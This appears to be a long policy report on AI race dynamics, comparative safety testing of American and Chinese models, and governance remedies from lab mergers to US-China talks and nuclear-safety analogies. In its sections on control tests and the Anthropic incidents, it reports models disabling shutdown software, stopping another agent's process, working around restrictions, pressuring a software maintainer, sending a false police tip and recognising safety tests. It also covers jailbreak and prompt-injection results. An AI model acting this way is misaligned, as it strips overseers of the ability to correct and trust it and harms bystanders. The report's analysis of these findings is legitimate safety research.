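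The designers' choices influence all of these results. A player who receives AI talent every turn, and a chart of technologies to unlock with it, will probably unlock them. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed rapid progress, partly to keep the game dramatic. In the looser early versions, the outcome of each action depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. Players were also told to make about one move in ten something they thought only 10 per cent likely. This helps a group explore surprises, but it makes the frequency of any event in the games a poor guide to its probability.

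*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. Its evidence is what the facilitators remember and judge important, and the game also contains the facilitators' own assumptions. Running many games makes it less likely that a pattern comes from one unusual group, but it doesn't remove a bias that every game shares.

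Role play deserves some trust. In research cited by Avin and colleagues, people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in someone else's position. But nobody can check a game about AGI against the real outcome. Avin and colleagues also cite evidence that players read the same briefing differently depending on their role. An American official who plays the Chinese president can therefore show what that official believes about China, and perhaps how such a belief could lead to a race, but not what Chinese leaders would do.

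In other games, nobody plays a rival country. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises in which participants face a crisis for American security and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. Such an exercise can show how Americans might argue among themselves about a Chinese breakthrough, but the scenario's writers decide how China responds.

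### From a short game to laboratories and states

The small stakes are probably not the most important objection to the online experiment, though they are the most obvious. People copied a rival's carelessness with only £2 at stake and no grudge or pressure from shareholders, so they don't seem to need a huge prize to behave this way. A larger sum might make them think harder about the danger or want more badly to win, and we can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

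The game's greater limitation is that a setback harms only the winner. In most models of AGI races, a disaster harms everybody, which gives each developer an additional reason to be careful. Shared harm can also lead developers to race at an expected loss, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. The game tests neither effect. It also leaves out enmity, because players have no reason to mind a stranger's victory beyond losing the prize.

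The decisions also differ from those in a real AI race. Each volunteer chose alone, within two minutes, and couldn't negotiate or promise anything. An AI laboratory has engineers who can object and a board that can overrule its chief executive, and a government can inspect a rival or sign a treaty with it. These could slow a race, but the same institutions can also make it harder to leave once investors or generals have committed to winning.

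Inexpensive experiments could fill some of the gaps. Researchers could have some people develop alone and put others into races of two, five and fifteen, with the same earnings at stake for each player. They could make one player's setback wipe out everyone's money, and tell some players truthfully which country their rivals come from. If players who knew they were facing people from a rival country still copied each other's Safe choices as readily as compatriots do, that would be the first direct evidence that a race between countries need not be more dangerous than a race within one.

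## Are models from some countries less safe, and is design the reason?

Testers in several countries have run the same safety tests on American and Chinese models, and in most of these tests the Chinese models were easier to misuse. The evidence that they are harder to control is much weaker. Neither difference seems to come from unfamiliar technology. Few of the tests included models from other countries.

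### Architecture and training

The leading American and Chinese models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Some may still learn from American models more directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 lags so far behind in cyberattacks. Because the designs are so closely related, a safety method that works on an American model will probably work on a Chinese one.

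The countries differ more in what they fund alongside language models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies this work through Chinese-language sources. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) reports that many AI scientists and large companies in the United States and Europe see language models as the most promising path to AGI, while China takes a broader view. CSET describes several other approaches that China also supports. Embodied AI puts a model in a robot, drone or vehicle, where it can learn from the effects of its actions. Brain-inspired AI imitates features of the nervous system, such as the brief pulses neurons use to communicate. Hybrid systems connect a computer to a living brain.

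Some Chinese scientists criticise language models as "big data, small task" systems, which need vast amounts of text to learn something limited. They would prefer a system that learns many tasks from a few examples, as a child does. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* finds that significant resources go to such alternatives. But large models still account for a significant part of China's AI investment, according to Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) in *Wuhan's AI Development*.

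Western researchers have similar ideas. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which was in the 2020 census, spent ten years trying to simulate the brain. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded a company to build AI that learns how the physical world works, and François Chollet's company, Ndea, wants to build AI that learns from very few examples. Google DeepMind and many start-ups make models for robots. The difference is one of degree. In China these approaches are part of national policy, while in the United States they depend more on individual companies and their investors.

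### Safety methods for other kinds of AI

No system built on these other designs is publicly known to rival the best language models across most cognitive tasks. If one ever does, only some of today's safety methods would work on it.

The safety methods most likely to carry over to other designs don't depend on how a system works inside. A developer can limit who uses a robot's software, release it in stages, restrict what the robot may do or cut its power, whatever kind of network controls it. Switching off a hybrid system is more complicated because part of it is a person. The if-then structure of a safety framework would also carry over, but developers would need new tests, because asking a model to explain a laboratory procedure reveals little about what a robot could do in a laboratory.

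Methods that rely on text are more fragile. Testers often send a language model thousands of harmful requests and count its refusals, which is impossible with a system that takes in camera images and produces only movements. Such a system also leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to read. Many robots will probably combine the two designs, though. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a plan in which developers first build a "brain" that can use language and understand images. A monitor could read what such a brain writes when it plans, but not the fast reactions of the software that moves the arms.

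Researchers would probably have to rebuild the tools they use to look inside a model if it were a different kind of network. They can now find patterns in a language model's activity that correspond to ideas such as deception. The same mathematics might find patterns in another kind of network, but researchers would have to work out again what those patterns mean.

A system that learns from very little data would weaken two other protections. Some developers remove dangerous biology from their training data, but this achieves less if the system can learn the missing material from a few documents after release. The European Union's AI Act also presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An equally capable system that needed far less computing power would fall below that threshold, and the European Commission would have to notice it and designate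 it separately.

Outsiders may get some warning before any of this is needed. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* shows that they can follow Chinese work on brain-inspired AI through public documents.

### Behaviour, release and testing

The most obvious national trait of Chinese models comes from regulations that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics to DeepSeek-R1 and a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers consistently differed from the others, but those from a copy of R1 on Amazon's servers did not. So a model's behaviour can depend on who runs it as well as on who trained it.

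Chinese developers handle politics differently. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to the same 32 political questions and found four different strategies. Alibaba's Qwen gave the Communist Party's framing 94 per cent of the time. DeepSeek did so 78 per cent of the time and made factual errors in 34 per cent of its answers, while Z.ai's GLM was largely accurate. Such bias and errors matter to anyone learning about Chinese history, but a model that repeats official history is no more likely to escape human control or help with a biological attack.

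China and the United States differ most in how they release models. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Chinese officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

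China's open release of models may be changing. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to leave basic models unrestricted, require a security review for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outside China, Meta, OpenAI and Mistral have also published weights.

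Testing before release is harder to compare because Chinese developers publish results for few of their models. Outside testers also have less access to Chinese models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026. When the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI tested a DeepSeek model that autumn, it had to use the same public service as any customer.

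The Chinese government does some of the safety work that American companies do themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that experts from Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. In July 2026, the authorities were also building a safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, links the benchmark to concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

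Chinese state bodies have given less attention to loss of control. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator has since drawn attention to it.

The July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute show a similar imbalance. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- for current harms, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind (C) and well above Meta (D-) and xAI (F). For risk assessment, Z.ai and Alibaba each received an F, while the three leading American companies each received a C+.

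### Tests of misuse and security

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published the best-known comparisons. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 per cent.

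Later Chinese models have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an open-weight model from June 2026 with American and other Chinese models:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers tried public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose.
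- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.
- No publicly known attack managed to hijack it, meaning that instructions hidden in an email or document never made it work for an attacker. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks developed specially for it, though not as long as the American closed models.

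CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full abilities, so the results don't show how those models' safeguards would have performed.

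Chinese researchers have also found American models harder to misuse. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), from a group in Beijing, reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke the rules very rarely, with or without jailbreaks. One DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, broke them in 11.67 per cent of cases even without a jailbreak.

*ELBench* (2026), which tests models for use in education, shows that safety scores depend heavily on what is tested. Chinese models scored between 94.7 and 99.7 per cent on refusing unsuitable requests, and American models between 39.5 and 50.4 per cent. Some of those requests concerned subjects sensitive only in a particular region, so part of the gap probably reflects local rules. When testers tried to get round the safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent and Claude 90.2, while several Chinese models scored between 40 and 70.

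### Tests of control

Fewer studies compare how models behave when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. *The Shadow Self* (2026) looks for harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself rather than a user's bad intentions. The table gives simple averages of the ten rates reported for each model.

| Model | Country | Average rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
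| GPT-5 | US | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | US | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 | US | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 | US | 21% |
| Qwen 3, largest version | China | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 25% |
| Qwen 3, all eight versions | China | 17–25% |

The American models do better, but only by a few percentage points. Rates vary slightly more among the eight versions of Qwen 3, which come from one company and differ mainly in size, than among all the other models in the table. The smallest version has the lowest rate of all, perhaps because it is too weak to carry out a harmful plan.

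Fangcun ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model was safer than earlier V4 models in several tests. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of trials. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun did not run the same tests on American models, so the results are better evidence on whether the problem exists in China than on whether it is worse there.

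Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in real use. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured how often models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai recognise a test in which fictional events threaten the model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American ones. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it almost 80 per cent of the time. Comparing an American model that recognises a test with a Chinese one that doesn't may therefore overstate the American model's relative safety, although this bias should shrink as Chinese models recognise tests more often.

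In its first monitoring report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI tracked models from 15 developers for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at low risk, while risk was rising for xAI's Grok and falling for DeepSeek and Qwen. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. That August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

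### Other explanations for the gap

The difference between open and closed models explains part of the gap in misuse. In its security and safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models with their outer filters on, as the public uses them. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without such filters, as a person hosting them would. This is a fair measure of how much help a criminal could get, but a poor measure of how carefully each developer trained its model. CAISI warns that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own online services might give different results. It adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, so even a model that refused every harmful request in testing would offer limited protection.

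Age and ability also affect comparisons of model safety. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. If safety methods improve every month, a comparison with the newest American model favours the United States. However, CAISI's safeguard tests also included Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026 with cyber abilities similar to GLM-5.2's. Lower ability is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in safety.

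Money may also be part of the reason. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, far less than OpenAI's or Google's. A company of that size can copy a richer rival's model design more easily than it can build a large safety department. But money doesn't guarantee careful testing, as xAI shows.

A test's language and number of questions can also change its result. *Detection Is Cheap* found that models follow different political rules when the question is in Chinese. With eight questions, Kimi K2 seemed to treat topics sensitive to the Communist Party very differently from other topics, with a gap of 88 percentage points. With 32 questions, the gap was 9 points, and similar gaps for a DeepSeek model and a MiniMax model disappeared.

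Finally, evaluators have interests of their own. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, and its 2025 report on DeepSeek discusses risks to American national security. That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Some comes from China, where neither Concordia AI nor the Beijing group behind *ForesightSafety Bench* has an obvious reason to favour Anthropic. But results differ among Chinese tests. *DeepSight* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking safest of 14 models on frontier risks, with a score of 74.9 against 73.1 for GPT-5.2. Kimi came last on manipulation, so the overall ranking depends heavily on how much weight each danger gets.

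### Differences between developers in one country

Chinese models differ a great deal in safety, so a model's country of origin does not determine how safe it is. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four of them on 9,415 questions in Chinese. Kimi K2.5 gave unsafe answers 28 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 24 per cent, while Qwen 3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 gave them much less often. Kimi K2.5 was also less helpful than DeepSeek V3.2, refusing almost three times as many questions.

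*ForesightSafety Bench* found a similar split. In one group of tests, Kimi K2 broke the rules in 1.3 per cent of cases without jailbreaks and 18 per cent with them. The rates for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 were 3 per cent without jailbreaks and 2.4 per cent with them. Both developers are in Beijing, work under the same regulations and publish their weights, so none of these factors explains the difference, which most likely comes from how they trained their models to resist jailbreaks.

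American developers differ at least as much, with a two-grade gap between Anthropic and xAI. Country is therefore mainly a rough guide to whether a developer publishes its weights and how much it invests in resisting misuse. Either choice could change quickly. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, anyone could remove its safeguards too, even though neither the model's architecture nor the developer's country would have changed.

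### The incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic had the best grade for its safety framework in July 2026, yet its models were involved in several serious incidents that year. In a test by AISI that month, Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. AISI reran the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

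The incident shows that a leading developer's training had not taught the model to leave strangers alone, and that the remaining protection came from filters and restrictions outside the model. It is not evidence that the protections around the public version failed, because AISI ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

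Anthropic also reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), that its own model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported in October that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

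These actions resemble what Fangcun saw in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which stopped another agent's program because it needed the memory. In both countries, models trained to finish tasks sometimes treat restrictions as obstacles to get around. This similarity suggests that the weakness comes more from a shared training method than from the country where a model is developed. It also fits Concordia AI's finding that safety against loss of control has stagnated while misuse safeguards have improved.

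A safety framework mostly governs whether and how a developer may release a model. It offers less protection while the company or an outside institute is still testing the model, which is when these incidents happened. Anthropic described the impact of the unintended actions as minimal, but it could not have known in advance that a model with internet access would do so little damage.

Frameworks may do more to help developers notice and respond to problems. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low", partly because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In October, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A developer without a framework could have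 taken the same steps, but outsiders would have had no published rules to hold it to.

The number of known incidents is a bad measure of safety, because an incident becomes known only if the developer looks for it and discloses it. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI may have had similar cases that nobody found or reported. The danger also extends beyond Anthropic. METR studied internal models at four American companies, all of which have published frameworks, and concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge, at least on a small scale.

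## Would fewer projects or common rules lower the risk?

If many rival projects make an unsafe system more likely, governments could merge some of them, bargain with their rivals or hold every developer to the same rules. Merging would mainly reduce the number of attempts, while a bargain would reduce rivalry. Common rules would do the most to restrain the least careful developers. Each remedy can also worsen another part of the problem.

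### Merging the Western projects

Some plans for governing AI would bring all Western AGI development into a single project with close ties to the American government. Forethought's essay examines how this would affect racing, security and the distribution of power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, but this might lower the risk less than expected, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a big official project could be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it harder to defend a pause. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues,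 two bitter enemies can be more dangerous than ten mild rivals, so a merger that turned commercial rivalry into national rivalry could raise the risk.

A merger would leave thieves with fewer targets, and the merged project could use the government's own defences. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought therefore doubts that a merger would do much to stop China from stealing a model. It thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves, who could not get past better defences even if they were more tempted to try.

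Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development is "probably net bad", though it considers the question very uncertain. The deciding factor is the risk of concentrated power. A project without competitors would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose misconduct. It would also be easier for someone to give the AI a secret loyalty to a small group, which could then use it in a coup.

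That guess depends on how dangerous AI is. The essay puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, but accepts that a higher risk of AI takeover, or of world-ending technologies spreading, could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Scher's reply on LessWrong that more projects mean more draws from the urn is stronger if the risk is higher.

Merging the Western developers would only cut the number of projects at or near the frontier from fifteen to ten, nine of them Chinese. If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of building an unsafe system, the chance of at least one would fall from 54 to 40 per cent. The merger might reduce the risk by more than this if it replaced the safety practices of xAI and Mistral with those of Anthropic, and by less if it did the reverse.

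Forethought also describes arrangements between these extremes. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then let several companies adapt and sell models nearly as capable as its best one. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second arrangement would keep several independent projects and let the central body stop a reckless one, a power nobody has under a voluntary safety framework.

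### A bargain between leader and laggard

Neither kind of Western arrangement would bind China, so Stafford and Trager ask whether the leader in a race could persuade a rival to drop out. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery could be the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period.

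Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both stop cooperating for good. The bargain reduces the number of attempts as well as the rivalry, because only the leader tries new technology and the laggard receives what the leader has already tested.

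The laggard will accept the deal only if it is far enough behind to prefer a steady supply of technology to its own chance of winning. But it must also be close enough that the leader fears being overtaken, or the leader won't share. In one example, the harm to a state from losing is four times the benefit of winning in each period. The laggard refuses the deal when it is one discovery behind, both sides accept it at two, and the leader refuses at three or more. If the harm from losing only equals the benefit of winning, the leader refuses at every gap. Higher stakes can therefore make the deal easier to reach, because they give the leader more to fear.

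The gap needs to be in this middle range only when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough for a state to keep researching with almost no hope of winning. If these discoveries are worth less, a state that is far enough behind will drop out even without a deal. If they are worth much more, the bargain fails whatever the gap.

Paying the laggard to stop sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. As the gap widened, the leader would eventually have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard strong enough to return to the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. The deal can sometimes hold even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is cheating, for example when the breakthrough is so distant that secret research isn't worth its cost.

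Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty is imperfect evidence for sharing, though, because some studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that states which received civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, even though joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

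AI would be harder to divide in this way. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but an AI model that writes software for a bank may also help its owner build the next model. A laggard could not easily use the first ability and give up the second. The model of this bargain also assumes that technology the leader has tested is safe for the laggard. If the leader's tests missed a flaw, both countries would end up with it.

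By contrast, the United States currently limits chip sales to try to widen its lead over China, but offers China nothing for staying behind. In the model, a wider gap can make the leader less willing to offer a deal later.

### When states might stop for their own sake

A moratorium would require more of the leader, because it would have to hold back too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In the paper's model, a state can race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if its system wins, or pause to make its system safe, which removes the risk but slows the state down. A state with a large lead can pause and still win.

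Whether a state races or pauses depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe victory. In a simplified version of the game, the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that pauses has a 10 per cent chance of beating one that races. If a catastrophe would be less than about twice as bad as victory would be good, each state races whatever the other does. If it would be more than about 22 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those limits, each state wants to do what the other does, so they need to trust each other more than they need to be persuaded of the danger.

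If the pausing state's chance of winning rises to 30 per cent, the limits fall to about 0.9 and 2.8. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that a pause becomes easier when states are less certain that a sprint will succeed and when the winner's advantage is smaller.

When states are unequal, the leader can also pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader's restraint therefore doesn't guarantee that the race has stopped.

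All these cases depend on how bad the two governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Most of this evidence concerns experts and the American public, and it doesn't show what either country's leaders would give up. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. This doesn't affect the paper's mathematics, but it is a reason for some caution about their optimism over public opinion.

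In the model, both states face the same risk from racing and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. If one government thinks loss of control is a fantasy, it will expect almost no harm from it and will race. Evidence that persuades only the more worried government would then lead that government to hold back while the other races, rather than lead to a moratorium.

### The White House accord

The most prominent U.S. attempt at common rules is far more modest. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

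Under the accord, as Gan describes it, each company should have four layers of protection. Internal controls should monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are. A team inside the company should make sure the controls work, an independent outsider should audit or evaluate them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. Its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

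All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed the accord. Since xAI had the lowest score of the five, a competent outside auditor there could do more good than another one at Anthropic. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether xAI's auditor is competent. The accord also leaves out every Chinese and European developer.

It sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. If it led every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would respond by racing faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

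A promise by one careful company would not achieve much either. If one of three labs slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumed 75 per cent risk, and Gan does not measure how well audits work. Still, they illustrate a gap in the accord, because a company can pass every audit under it and still feel that it has no time to fix what the auditors find.

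### Talks between the United States and China

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and Chinese governments had held a first dialogue on AI by late September 2026. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

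In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gives no details of them. In the same week, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.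 The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

So far, the talks address accidents and misunderstandings more than the race itself. Keeping people in charge of military operations could prevent a disastrous mistake in a crisis, but it would not stop a company from training a model that escapes its control. The incident channel is more relevant. If a Chinese developer found that its model had disabled its own monitoring, American developers could check their models for the same behaviour, and vice versa. But this would require each government to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure. In 1986, the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

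### Testing institutes and international standards

Government testers have begun to work together, though mostly among friendly countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have tested models together to find out why laboratories get different results. In December 2025, the network changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. China was not a founding member and set up its own counterpart to the national institutes in 2025.

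A shared method is useful even without a shared rule, because it lets one country trust another's results. But the network cannot block a release, and its founding members are home to only six of the fifteen leading developers. The American government has also opposed giving any international body authority over AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation set out a "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

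Technical standards reach more countries, because both American and Chinese experts take part in the international bodies that write them. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its work. The certificate doesn't show that any of the company's models would refuse to help with a biological attack or accept being shut down.

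### How different reactors became safer

Countries with nuclear power kept different reactor designs but came to share some rules. Most Western reactors use ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow neutrons, and the chain reaction needs slow neutrons to keep going. If the water boils away, the reaction weakens. The Soviet RBMK reactor used water for cooling but graphite to slow the neutrons. Because water also absorbs some neutrons, losing it could speed up the reaction. The RBMK also lacked the full containment building that surrounds most Western reactors.

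Its control rods had another flaw. A length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and briefly strengthened the reaction there. On 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running a test at low power with nearly all the rods raised. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged and the reactor exploded.

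The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, first put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators. Its 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. The report still criticized some of the operators' actions as badly judged, but found that others had not broken the rules in force at the time. Engineers had noticed the control-rod effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers said they would correct it but did not, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

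An unusual design created the danger, but weak institutions allowed it to remain. A Western checklist might have missed the problem, but Soviet engineers had already found it. They lacked a regulator with the independence and power to make the designers act.

After the accident, engineers altered the remaining RBMKs without turning them into Western reactors. They added neutron absorbers, used more highly enriched fuel and changed the control rods. They also cut the time the rods took to enter the core from about 18 seconds to 12. The changes to the core reduced the extra reactivity from losing water by more than four-fifths. Russia was still running seven RBMKs in 2024, and none has had a comparable accident since.

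The institutions changed too. In 1989, the companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It sends engineers from other plants, often in other countries, to inspect a member's plant and tell its managers in confidence what to improve. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in 1996. Its members must assess the safety of their plants, answer other members' questions at regular meetings, and separate their regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The convention prescribes no type of reactor and has no penalties.

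The effects of these institutions are hard to separate from those of the physical repairs. The institutions also did not prevent every disaster. Japan belonged to the convention, and the owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to the operators' association, when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011. Stronger pressure over the RBMK sometimes came from elsewhere. Lithuania closed both of its reactors because the European Union made this a condition of membership.

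### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers could calculate what would happen to an RBMK reactor that lost its water, and could check the calculation on a working one. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model's tendency to deceive its developer, so an inspector from another AI company might be no more able to find the flaw than the people who trained the model.

The Soviet government knew where every RBMK reactor was and could order safety changes to all of them, but nobody can do that for the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. An unsafe AI system could also copy itself.

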